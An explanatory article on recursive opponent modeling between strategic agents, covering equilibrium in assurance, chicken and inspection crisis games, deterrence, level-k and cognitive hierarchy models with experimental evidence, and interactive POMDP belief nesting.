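# Recursive opponent modeling and level-k reasoning between AI strategic agents

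## Background: best responses, nested predictions and three crisis games

Recursive opponent modeling means choosing an action by predicting an opponent who is making the same kind of prediction. A goalkeeper does this when facing a penalty, as does a poker player judging whether a bluff will be recognized. AI agents do it when they negotiate, bid or plan military moves against each other, because each agent has to predict the other's predictions.

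Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes these as cases in which one agent's best action depends on what she expects others to do, while their best actions depend on what they expect of her. Because these expectations depend on each other, reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think" has no natural last step. Two agents who reason this way might settle on stable behavior, keep changing their behavior endlessly as each new prediction upsets the one before it, or overreason, meaning that one or both finish worse off than if they had stopped a step earlier. The central question about agents that model each other's models is when each of these outcomes occurs.

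### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. When a player is uncertain what the opponent will do, it multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results.

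A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what it expects the other side to do. Carrying an umbrella is a best response to a forecast of rain, and carrying it doesn't affect whether it rains. An opponent, unlike the weather, may predict the agent's choice and respond to that prediction.

A *pure strategy* is a definite choice of action. A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities over actions, such as diving left six times in ten. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considers sets of strategies, one for each player. One set "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set that counters itself, meaning that each strategy is a best response to the others and nobody gains by changing alone. Nash proved that every game with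 finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The proof treats "find the best responses" as an operation that takes in one set of strategies and returns the sets that counter it. A theorem of Kakutani's guarantees that some set is among its own results, and that set is an equilibrium. The proof does not show how to reach an equilibrium or how many a game has.

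Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* splits the concept into two conditions: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. Opponent modeling is mostly about the beliefs. An agent can compute its best response correctly and still lose badly if its beliefs about its opponent are wrong.

In his doctoral thesis, Nash gave two explanations of how players might reach an equilibrium. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) presents both. One relies on reasoning alone. Rational players who know the whole structure of the game play it once, and each tries to work out what rational players would do. Any prediction they reach must still hold when both players know it. If one of them would then prefer to do something else, the prediction fails, so only an equilibrium can meet this condition. However, the argument requires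 the equilibrium to be unique. If there are several, each meets the condition, and the players may not be able to work out which one to expect by reasoning alone.

Nash's other answer is that players learn. Members of large populations meet at random to play the same game repeatedly. They need not understand the game; they only notice which actions have worked well. If every action is in use at the start and the frequencies of the actions eventually settle, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, under fairly broad assumptions about how people imitate success. But the frequencies may not settle. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found that even in some games with only two players and two actions each, players who adapt quickly keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it.

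The difference between the two answers matters in practice for AI agents. A system trained on millions of simulated contests has had many rounds to learn from. But if its operators then consult it in a real crisis that happens once, against an opponent it has never faced, it has to rely on reasoning.

### Three crisis games

Three small games cover most of what can happen. In the table, the payoff of the player named first comes first.

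| Game | Payoffs | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Both hold: 4, 4. Strike against hold: 3, 0. Both strike: 2, 2. | Both hold; both strike | Each holds with probability 2/3 |
| Chicken | Both swerve: 3, 3. Straight against swerve: 4, 1. Both straight: −6, −6. | One goes straight, the other swerves (either way round) | Each goes straight with probability 1/8 |
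| Inspection | Guard and raider at the same gate: 1, −1. At different gates: −1, 1. | None | Each picks either gate with probability 1/2 |

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, is not in the table. In a single round, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so a better forecast of the opponent doesn't change the best choice, though it can matter when the game is repeated. Pangallo and colleagues class it among the games with a single pure equilibrium, which players can find by eliminating actions that are never worth taking. In assurance, chicken and inspection, the best action depends on what the opponent does, so prediction can help.

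**Assurance.** Suppose the other side holds with probability *p*. Holding has an expected payoff of 4*p*, because it earns 4 against a side that holds and nothing against a side that strikes. Striking has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. An agent certain of the other's action should therefore match it, so both sides holding and both sides striking are equilibria. At *p* = 2/3 the two actions have the same expected payoff, which gives the mixed equilibrium.

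This resembles a crisis between two armed states that would both prefer peace but would each rather attack than be attacked. It is a version of Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if all of them help to trap the stag. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies that story to states with no authority above them to enforce agreements. An attack can follow even if neither side wants anything the other has, as long as each doubts the other or doubts that the other trusts it. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether such doubts can multiply, so that a small initial chance of attack grows as each side adds its fear of what the other fears.

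With the payoffs above, small doubts about the other side can give a peaceful state a reason to strike first. Suppose one side sees a 10 percent chance that the other is aggressive. Holding is still better, because the 90 percent chance that the other side holds is well above the two-thirds threshold. Now add a 25 percent chance that the other side is peaceful but expects an attack and will strike first to avoid being caught. The probability that it holds drops to 65 percent, which gives holding an expected payoff of 2.6 and striking 2.65. If the other side can reconstruct this calculation, it should strike too.

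Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they hold, but it is the more fragile of the two. Harsanyi and Selten, whose work Kuhn and colleagues also discuss, proposed a measure of this called *risk dominance*. In two-player, two-action games like this one, it is calculated by multiplying what each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is considered safer. Each side would lose 1 by leaving "both hold" and 2 by leaving "both strike", giving products of 1 and 4, so war is the safer equilibrium by this measure.

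**Chicken.** Two drivers head toward each other, and the one who turns aside is humiliated. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* ranks the outcomes from best to worst for each driver as going straight while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. Suppose these outcomes have payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −6. If the other driver goes straight with probability *s*, the expected payoff is 3 − 2*s* for swerving and 4 − 10*s* for going straight. These are equal when *s* = 1/8, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight one time in eight. The drivers then crash in an average of one encounter in 64, and each has an expected payoff of 2.75, slightly less than the 3 they would get if both always swerved. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

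The corresponding crisis is a standoff over something both sides want, as in an island dispute or a blockade, where each side hopes the other will back down and both dread a fight. An agent in chicken should swerve if it expects its opponent to go straight, whereas an agent in assurance should strike if it expects a strike. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, write that in the stag hunt "aggression feeds on itself", and they treat chicken as a model of preemption and deterrence. A reputation for recklessness therefore helps an agent in chicken but is dangerous in assurance, and agents in a real crisis are not told which game they are in.

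**Inspection.** A guard and a raider each pick one of two gates. A guard who expects the raider at the north gate goes north. A raider who foresees this goes south, a guard who foresees that also goes south, and a raider who foresees that goes north again. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. In equilibrium, each player must randomize so that the other expects the same payoff from either gate. If the guard stands at the north gate with probability *g*, the raider earns 1 − 2*g* on average by going north and 2*g* − 1 by going south. These are equal only at *g* = 1/2, and the same calculation applies to the raider.

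Patrols, smuggling and a network defender's choice of which system to watch all have this structure. Another example is Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty, which von Neumann and Morgenstern analyzed in 1944 and Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells. Holmes can leave the train at Canterbury or stay on to Dover, and he dies if Moriarty picks the same station. Each man can always reason one step further than the other, so von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended that Moriarty go to Dover with a certain probability.

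Harsanyi pointed out a weakness of mixed equilibria, which is that each player has infinitely many other best responses. Against a raider who picks gates by a fair coin, the guard averages zero whatever the guard does, so the guard's only reason to stay at 50/50 is the risk that the raider will notice a departure. If the raider instead goes north 60 percent of the time, a guard who always stays at the north gate gains an average of 0.2 a round. Even a clever guard has no advantage over a raider who uses a fair coin, so randomizing is a crude but complete defense against an opponent that reasons more deeply.

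### Deterrence as a change of best response

A threat deters an opponent if it stops attack from being the opponent's best response. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960), then an economist at the RAND Corporation, used a table in which the United States and the Soviet Union each choose between Wait and Strike. He described the goal of American policy as ensuring that Strike always looks worse than Wait in Soviet calculations. Those calculations include the Soviet estimate of how likely an American strike is. Ellsberg called the estimate at which the Soviets would be indifferent between Wait and Strike the "critical risk".

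In the assurance game the critical risk is 1/3, which is 1 minus the 2/3 threshold. (Ellsberg's table leaves out the case in which both strike, so his formula gives 1/4 for the same payoffs.) Suppose one side acquires weapons that do more damage if it strikes first, and its opponent's payoff from being struck while holding falls from 0 to −4. For the opponent, holding now has an expected payoff of 8*p* − 4, against *p* + 2 for striking. Holding is best only if *p* is at least 6/7, so the critical risk drops to 1/7. Ellsberg made this objection to placing poorly protected missiles in Europe. He argued that they would add little to retaliation, since a surprise attack could destroy them, but would give the Soviets more reason to attack by making them more afraid of being struck first.

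Threats also have to be believable. Nash remarked that carrying out a threat is generally not "something A would want to do, just of itself". A driver in chicken may announce that she will go straight. But if the other driver has visibly locked his steering wheel, she loses 6 by keeping her word and gets 1 by swerving. Selten's refinement of equilibrium, *subgame perfection*, requires each player's plan to remain part of an equilibrium from every later point at which play could start afresh. This rules out solutions that rest on threats a player would not want to carry out. So whether a threat deters depends on the opponent's model of the threatener, specifically on what the opponent thinks the threatener would do if the threat failed.

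### Where recursion enters

An agent's model of how its opponent models it can be part of its reasoning before a move, the beliefs it revises during play, or its learning rule. The guard and raider example shows the differences most clearly.

Before a move, the guard has only the payoffs and a general idea of what raiders are like. It might start by guessing what an unthinking raider would do, such as always take the nearer gate. It could then work out what a raider would do if it expected the guard to know this, and so on. Level-k models make this reasoning precise by fixing the number of steps.

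During play, the guard can also use the raider's past moves. If the raider has gone north after each failed raid, the guard can infer what kind of reasoner behaves that way and respond to that rather than to the last move alone. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, told language models how deeply their opponent reasoned in one condition and let them look up 30 of the opponent's past moves in the other. The models were much less accurate in the second condition, which suggests that reasoning about an opponent whose depth is known and working out that depth from past moves are separate skills. A raider who knows that the guard keeps a record can also manipulate it by going north a few times, accepting a lower payoff, to make a later raid on the south gate safe.

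Recursion in the learning rule concerns how a strategy changes from round to round. A *naive learner* improves its strategy as if its opponent's strategy were fixed, so a naive guard drifts toward whichever gate the raider has been using. A raider can anticipate that drift when it updates its own strategy. LOLA, a 2017 algorithm, does this by calculating how the opponent's next learning step depends on LOLA's current strategy. Such a raider need not reason explicitly when it chooses a gate, because its learned strategy already accounts for the guard's learning.

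## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy: reasoning a fixed number of steps

A guard who tries to outthink a raider needs a starting point for its reasoning and a rule for when to stop. Level-k models specify both, unlike equilibrium analysis, which specifies neither. A level-k agent stops after a fixed number of steps, so its beliefs may well be wrong.

### Two ways to count steps

In a *level-k* model every agent has a level: 0, 1, 2 and so on. A level-0 agent is non-strategic. It forms no view of its opponent, and the modeler simply assumes how it behaves. This assumed behavior is the *level-0 anchor*. A level-k agent takes its opponent to be level k − 1 and plays the best response. If *a*ₖ is the level-k action and BR means "best response to", then

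*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

When the two sides have different roles, each role has its own sequence of levels. A level-3 guard responds to a level-2 raider, who responds to a level-1 guard, who responds to a level-0 raider.

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22 and a level-3 player guesses 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, which no finite level reaches.

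A level-k agent is certain that its opponent stops exactly one step short of it. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, relaxed this. In their *cognitive hierarchy*, an agent best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in the proportions in which those levels really occur. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of the population at level k is

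f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k agent ignores everyone at its own level or above and rescales the rest, so the weight it puts on a lower level h is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

With τ = 1.5, about 22.3 percent of the population is level 0 and 33.5 percent is level 1. A level-2 agent considers only these two groups, so it rescales their shares to sum to 1 and expects a level-0 opponent 40 percent of the time and a level-1 opponent 60 percent of the time.

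The rationale for the Poisson form is that the ratio of f(k) to f(k − 1) is τ/k, which shrinks as k grows, as one would expect if working memory limits how far people can think. When Camerer and colleagues instead estimated the share of each level separately, the fit barely improved in four of five data sets.

At high levels, the two models give agents very different beliefs about their opponents. Suppose τ is 1.5 and an agent is at level 6. Under level-k, it believes that every opponent is at level 5, although only 1.4 percent of the population is. Under cognitive hierarchy, its beliefs cover levels 0 to 5 in the right proportions, and those levels make up 99.6 percent of the population. A cognitive-hierarchy agent's beliefs about the population therefore become more accurate as it reasons further.

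### How far people reason

Keynes described this kind of reasoning in 1936. He compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. He thought most investors worked at about the third degree of anticipation, and added that "there are some, I believe, who practice the fourth, fifth, and higher degrees".

In 1994 Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson ran an experiment in which people played ten games with three actions for each player. According to *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015), about a quarter of the players were level 1, half were level 2, a quarter played the equilibrium, and almost nobody was level 0. A 1995 follow-up with twelve games added a "worldly" type, who knows that the other types exist but thinks nobody else knows it.

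Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the guessing game with groups of 15 to 18 people, a prize of 20 German marks and a target of one-half, two-thirds or four-thirds of the average. When the target was below the average, almost half of the first guesses were close to one or two steps down from 50, and nobody chose 0. Across all the sessions, only 6 to 10 percent of the guesses reflected three steps or more. With a target of one-half, the best guess was about 13.5, close to the two-step guess of 12.5, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Guesses fell toward 0 over the four rounds, but the depth of reasoning did not increase. Two steps down from the previous round's average remained the most common choice throughout.

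Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games. The median was 1.55 and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21, so they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a game nobody has studied. In guessing games the estimate varied with the players, from 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 1.6 for American high school students to 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists.

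They also estimated how much a player could gain by using the model. In all five data sets, someone who best-responded to the cognitive-hierarchy forecast would have earned more than the subjects did, gaining roughly 20 to 70 percent of what a perfect forecast would have added. Equilibrium forecasts typically added about half as much, and in the games with mixed equilibria they would have cost the player money. This is a practical reason for an agent that has to predict a human opponent in an unfamiliar game to prefer the cognitive-hierarchy model to equilibrium, even though the model assumes that players have wrong beliefs about each other.

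Guessing games measure depth of reasoning imperfectly, because a player can reach the same number by other routes, such as ruling out guesses that could never win. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game that leaves little room for anything except level-k reasoning. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The obvious starting point is 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. Of 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, 74 percent asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Some chose lower numbers, but in written explanations afterward they often described these as guesses. Only one student explained a choice as four steps of reasoning.

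The players might have stopped at three steps because each step costs a shekel. Arad and Rubinstein checked this with a version in which every number from 11 to 19 guarantees the same amount, and the students still went no further. In another version, they made 20 more attractive by giving the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other asks for 11. The share choosing 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent. Players who expected more people to ask for 20 seem to have taken fewer steps themselves, which suggests that a player's measured level reflects what she expects of others as well as what she can work out.

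Ability probably matters too. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, discusses two experiments with a puzzle about dirty faces. Each of two players sees the other's face but not her own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face knows immediately that her own is dirty, but one who sees a dirty face has to wait and infer from the other's silence that hers is dirty too. About half of the subjects could not manage these two steps of reasoning. Lin argues that the game gives a good estimate of sophistication because nobody gains by acting less clever than she is. But a player who doubts the other's reasoning also has reason to hesitate.

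These limits don't necessarily apply to AI agents. The language models that Zhang and Sarkar tested mostly stayed accurate up to ten steps of reasoning when given their opponent's depth.

### The three crisis games, level by level

The table below runs the level-k iteration on assurance, chicken and inspection, with the payoffs given earlier.

| Level | Assurance, anchor 50/50 | Assurance, anchor holds 70% | Chicken, anchor 50/50 | Inspection: guard | Inspection: raider |
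|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | Usually holds | Random | North | North |
| 1 | Strike | Hold | Swerve | North | South |
| 2 | Strike | Hold | Straight | South | South |
| 3 | Strike | Hold | Swerve | South | North |
| 4 | Strike | Hold | Straight | North | North |
| 5 | Strike | Hold | Swerve | North | South |

In the assurance game, if level 0 holds half the time, holding has an expected payoff of 2 and striking 2.5, so level 1 strikes. The best response to a strike is to strike, so every higher level strikes too. If level 0 holds 70 percent of the time, holding yields 2.8 and striking 2.7, so level 1 and every higher level hold. The switch comes at two-thirds, the threshold from the equilibrium analysis. In both cases, level 0's assumed behavior determines level 1's action, and higher levels repeat that action because it is the best response to itself.

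With a 50/50 anchor, a level-1 player always picks the risk-dominant action in a symmetric game of this type, which here is to strike. Camerer and colleagues point out that playing safe becomes more tempting as the number of players grows. In their version of the stag hunt, cooperating yields 1 if everybody cooperates and 0 otherwise, while playing safe yields a sure payoff between 0 and 1. With two players, a level-1 player cooperates if the sure payoff is below 1/2. With three players, a level-1 player assumes two random opponents, who both cooperate only a quarter of the time, so the sure payoff has to be below 1/4. In experiments, larger groups do end up in the worse equilibrium more often.

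**Chicken.** Going straight is the better choice only if the other driver goes straight less than one time in eight. Against a 50/50 anchor, swerving is worth 2 and going straight −1, so level 1 swerves. Level 2 expects the other to swerve and goes straight for a payoff of 4. Level 3 expects the other to go straight and swerves. The levels alternate without end. Two level-2 drivers each expect the other to give way, and they crash for −6 apiece. Two level-1 drivers both swerve and get 3 each, even though both have wrong beliefs as well. (Mixed teams, where the members differ in depth, raise further problems that come later.)

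In the inspection game, a 50/50 level-0 anchor is useless because it gives level 1 no reason to prefer either gate. Suppose instead that the level-0 raider takes the north gate, which is nearer, and the level-0 guard also stands there. At each higher level, the guard chooses the same gate as the raider one level below, and the raider chooses the opposite gate from the guard one level below. Each side's choice therefore reverses after two levels and returns to the original after four.

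A player who reasons exactly one level deeper than its opponent always wins, but reasoning deeper than that can make it lose. A guard three levels deeper than the raider always stands at the wrong gate, because it expects a raider two levels deeper than the real one, and that raider would choose the other gate.

The repetition also makes it hard to work out an opponent's level from its actions. A guard at the north gate might be level 0, 1, 4 or 5. Zhang and Sarkar note that when each player has a limited set of numbers to choose from, the sequence of choices must eventually stop changing or start repeating, so past a certain point different depths produce the same action.

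### Why a mixture of levels alternates less

Cognitive hierarchy leads to quite different predictions for chicken. With the usual value τ = 1.5 and the same 50/50 anchor, the agent at each level calculates the probability that an opponent drawn from the lower levels goes straight, and it goes straight itself only if that probability is below 12.5 percent.

| Level | Share of population | Expected chance that the other goes straight | Payoff from swerving | Payoff from going straight | Action |
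|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | – | – | Random |
| 1 | 33.5% | 50% | 2.00 | −1.00 | Swerve |
| 2 | 25.1% | 20% | 2.60 | 2.00 | Swerve |
| 3 | 12.6% | 13.8% | 2.72 | 2.62 | Swerve |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 2.76 | 2.81 | Straight |
| 5 | 1.4% | 16.2% | 2.68 | 2.38 | Swerve |

A level-2 driver gives level 0 a weight of 40 percent. Half of level-0 drivers go straight, so the level-2 driver expects 20 percent of opponents to go straight. For a level-3 driver, the three lower levels make up 80.9 percent of the population, so level 0 has a weight of 22.3/80.9, or 27.6 percent, and the expected share going straight is 13.8 percent. For a level-4 driver, the weight is 22.3/93.4, or 23.9 percent, and the share is just under 12 percent. This is the first share below the threshold, so level-4 drivers go straight. A level-5 driver has to count them too, which raises the share to (11.2 + 4.7)/98.1,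 or 16.2 percent, so level-5 drivers swerve. At higher levels the share settles at 15.9 percent, and all of those drivers swerve.

Altogether, 15.9 percent of the population goes straight, compared with 12.5 percent in the mixed equilibrium. About one encounter in 40 ends in a crash, compared with one in 64 in equilibrium. Under the pure level-k rule, levels 2, 4, 6 and so on go straight. If the same population reasoned this way, 41 percent would go straight, about one encounter in six would end in a crash, and the average payoff would drop from 2.64 to 1.22.

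The two models differ in how far an agent's forecast can move from one level to the next. A level-k agent replaces its whole forecast at each step, so the expected chance of meeting a driver who goes straight jumps from 0 to 100 percent and back. In cognitive hierarchy, each step adds one new group to a mixture that already contains all the lower levels. Level 4's decision to go straight raises the forecast only from 11.9 to 16.2 percent, because level 4 is a small group. Camerer and colleagues call the process "pseudo-sequential" because higher-level players act as if they moved after the lower levels and could see what those had done. Level 4 goes straight because the share of drivers it expects to do so is just low enough for going straight to pay, but once level 5 includes level 4 in its forecast, going straight no longer pays.

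Evidence from market-entry games suggests that people behave somewhat like this. In these games, each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. As in chicken, a choice is best when not too many others make it. The number who enter tends to track the room available, even on the first try and without communication, which Daniel Kahneman said "looks like magic" to a psychologist. Cognitive hierarchy reproduces both this pattern and the small errors in it, with too many people entering small markets and too few entering large ones. In pure level-k reasoning, the levels instead alternate between entering and staying out, as they do for the drivers in chicken.

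The match with equilibrium in chicken is partly luck. At τ = 1, no strategic level goes straight, and the 18 percent of agents who do are all level 0. At τ = 2, level 3 already goes straight, and the share rises to 25 percent. So a population that reasons more deeply on average can be further from equilibrium. A larger τ also makes each agent put more weight on the level just below its own, so the model becomes more like level-k and the damping weakens.

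Damping also doesn't guarantee that both sides play well. If the inspection players use the same τ and the same north-gate anchor, every raider from level 1 up and every guard from level 2 up goes south. This removes the cycle, but 78 percent of the raiders now choose the south gate, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium, and a guard who always stands there gains an average of 0.55 per round.

### The choice of anchor

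Critics of level-k reasoning object that the modeler chooses how level 0 behaves, and the behavior of every higher level follows from that choice. The effect is extreme in assurance games, where that choice alone determines whether every level strikes or holds. Yet Stahl and Wilson found almost no level-0 players, so the difference between peace and a first strike in this model may depend on the behavior of an agent that exists only in other agents' reasoning.

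In Chicken, under cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, assuming that level 0 always swerves instead of choosing 50/50 about doubles the share of players who go straight, even though the assumption sounds more peaceful. Level 1 goes straight because level 0 swerves, and level 1 is such a large group that all the higher levels swerve, so the share going straight is 33.5 percent.

The usual assumption that level-0 players choose 50/50 rests on little evidence about how unthinking people behave. Camerer and colleagues call it a placeholder. They add that it is statistically convenient to have level 0 choose every action some of the time, because the model couldn't be fitted if it gave an observed choice zero probability. Other modelers adjust the level-0 assumption to the game, but Arad and Rubinstein are wary of this. They cite a study of hide-and-seek games that, under its assumptions about level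 0, fitted the data with many level-3 and level-4 players. A later analysis of players' written arguments in the same game found that the players didn't share a starting point and that few went more than two steps from their own.

One reply is to study games in which the anchor hardly matters. In the 11–20 game, the level-1 choice is 19 if level 0 always asks for 20, if it picks at random, and under many assumptions in between. This makes the game good for measuring depth of reasoning, but it doesn't help predict behavior in assurance games, where the anchor matters.

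Another option is to replace the arbitrary anchor with a policy that pursues a goal but doesn't model the opponent. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) does this in a simulated cyberattack on a six-node network. Its level-0 attacker is a learning program that adapts only to its own payoffs, and its level-1 defender uses forecasts of what this attacker will do. This anchor is more realistic than random choice, but its behavior changes as it learns. About two-thirds of the attacker's choices are random in the first ten rounds, compared with fewer than one in ten in the last ten. When the opponent learns, the modeler therefore has to keep updating the anchor after choosing it.

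### Whether a person has a level

Georganas and colleagues tested whether a player's level is a stable trait that carries over from one game to another. They used two families of games, four "undercutting" games similar in spirit to the 11–20 game and six two-person guessing games. They found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families. The ranking of players did not carry over either, so knowing that Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family did not help predict who would reason more deeply in the other. Short tests of strategic and general intelligence were also mostly no help in predicting levels. Levels were fairly consistent among the undercutting games but not at all among the guessing games.

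Stahl and Wilson had earlier reported that 35 of their 48 subjects were stable, but they used a lenient standard. A subject counted as stable if her later choices left at least a 15 percent probability that she was still the same type.

In defense of these models, the distribution of levels across a group looks much the same from study to study, including in the data of Georganas and colleagues, so someone who wants to predict a population may not need to know each member's level. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), concludes that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. An earlier version of the survey adds that these first responses matter even when players later learn their way to an equilibrium, because the starting point can determine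 which equilibrium they reach. This is a serious consideration in the assurance game, where one of the equilibria is war.

The reply about populations is less comforting in a crisis, where an agent faces one opponent and has to get that one right.

How well the model fits individuals also depends on how the experimenter prepares them. Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, found that level-k thinking explained most of the predictable departures from equilibrium in 16 such games. They gave longer instructions than Georganas and colleagues did and made sure subjects could work out a best response before starting. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompts people to reason in levels, and that other situations prompt other rules of thumb.

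A more ambitious reply treats depth as something people choose. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta model a player who takes another step only if the expected benefit outweighs the mental effort. She may also act at a lower level than she is capable of because she thinks her opponent won't reason as far. On this account, a person's level should change from game to game, and the model can be tested as long as those changes are predictable. Some of the older evidence supports this. When Camerer and colleagues compared guessing games with stakes of $1 and $4 per person, the estimated depth was about twice as high at $4. The evidence that people adjust to their opponents is weaker. Georganas and colleagues let subjects play against the person with the best test scores, the person with the worst and a random one. Some adjusted to the stronger opponent, but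 neither their test scores nor their levels predicted who would.

An agent that can watch its opponent for a while can also deal with unstable levels by estimating the level as it goes. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a simulated self-driving car that shares the road with a human driver. The car starts with a probability for each level the driver might have, revises those probabilities after every move it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected reward while keeping the chance of an unsafe situation below a set limit. Li and colleagues chose this design because a car that commits to one level can behave poorly when the driver isn't exactly one level below it.

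In both models, an agent assumes that every opponent reasons fewer steps than it does. Camerer and colleagues tried a version in which players realize that others may be at their own level. It fit five data sets worse, and it is harder to solve because the players at each level must be in equilibrium with one another. The original assumption may describe people fairly well, since they tend to be overconfident. But it prevents a level-2 driver in chicken from considering that the other driver might also be level 2, in which case they would crash.

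## What an agent can and cannot know about an opponent that reasons more deeply

Level-k models fix an agent's assumptions about its opponent in advance. An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly can instead estimate how that opponent reasons, as the simulated self-driving car did with the human driver. This works against opponents that reason less deeply than the agent, but the agent's own depth of reasoning limits what it can learn about those that reason more deeply.

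### Beliefs about beliefs as an algorithm

The standard model of acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates those probabilities after every action and observation, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff over the remaining moves. In the usual example, one door hides a prize and another hides a tiger. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1. The agent hears the growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. With one move left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90 percent sure where the tiger is.

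*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP, which can represent a second agent only as noise in the environment. In the extended version, called an *interactive POMDP*, an agent assigns probabilities to pairs, each made up of a state of the world and a model of the opponent. The model can be as simple as a fixed frequency for each move. It can also be a *type*, which combines the opponent's payoffs, actions and senses with its beliefs, possibly including beliefs about the first agent. Neither agent can see the other's beliefs, and each can change them only by doing something the other observes.

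Suppose the agent takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ. Its new belief that the world is in state s′ and the opponent fits model m′ is proportional to

Σ b(s, m) · P(aⱼ | m) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · P(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · P(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here b is the old belief, and aⱼ and oⱼ are the opponent's action and observation, neither of which the agent sees. The sum covers every combination that would turn an earlier model m into m′.

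Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through an update with two agents, A and B, facing the same doors. Each also usually hears a creak when the other opens a door. At the start, A thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and knows that B does too. A listens. To predict B's move, A solves B's planning problem and finds that B should also listen. A then considers what B may have heard. A growl on the left would raise B's belief that the tiger is on the left to 85 percent, and a growl on the right would lower it to 15 percent. Finally, A accounts for its own observation, a growl on the left and no creak.

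| Tiger | B's belief that the tiger is on the left | A's probability before its own observation | A's probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| Left | 15% | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| Right | 85% | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| Right | 15% | 42.5% | 12.75% |

A is now 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5 percent sure that B thinks so too. If both listen again and A hears another growl on the left, A's confidence rises to 97 percent, and A estimates a 70 percent chance that B has also heard two growls on the left. If B has heard both and has one move left, it would open the right-hand door. A can therefore forecast B's next action from beliefs it cannot observe.

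An agent that treats B as noise has to use the same forecast throughout the game. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's three-move version, that forecast gives B a 10 percent chance of opening each door and an 80 percent chance of listening. An agent that tracks B's beliefs, even if it starts with no idea what they are, can put the chance of listening at 96.6 percent when two moves remain. Tracking makes no difference in a one-move game, and its value grows as the game gets longer.

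### Why the nesting has to stop

Most of the computation goes into the term P(aⱼ | m). To calculate it, A has to solve B's planning problem. If B is modeling A, A must also solve the planning problem that B attributes to A, and so on down the levels. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out that in an interactive POMDP, inference requires planning and planning requires inference. If the nesting never ends, no program can finish the calculation, but one can approximate the answer.

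Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build beliefs from the bottom up. An agent with nesting depth 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. It corresponds to level 1 in a level-k model because it best-responds to an opponent that doesn't reason. An agent with depth 1 has beliefs about the world and about depth-0 opponents, and each further depth adds one layer.

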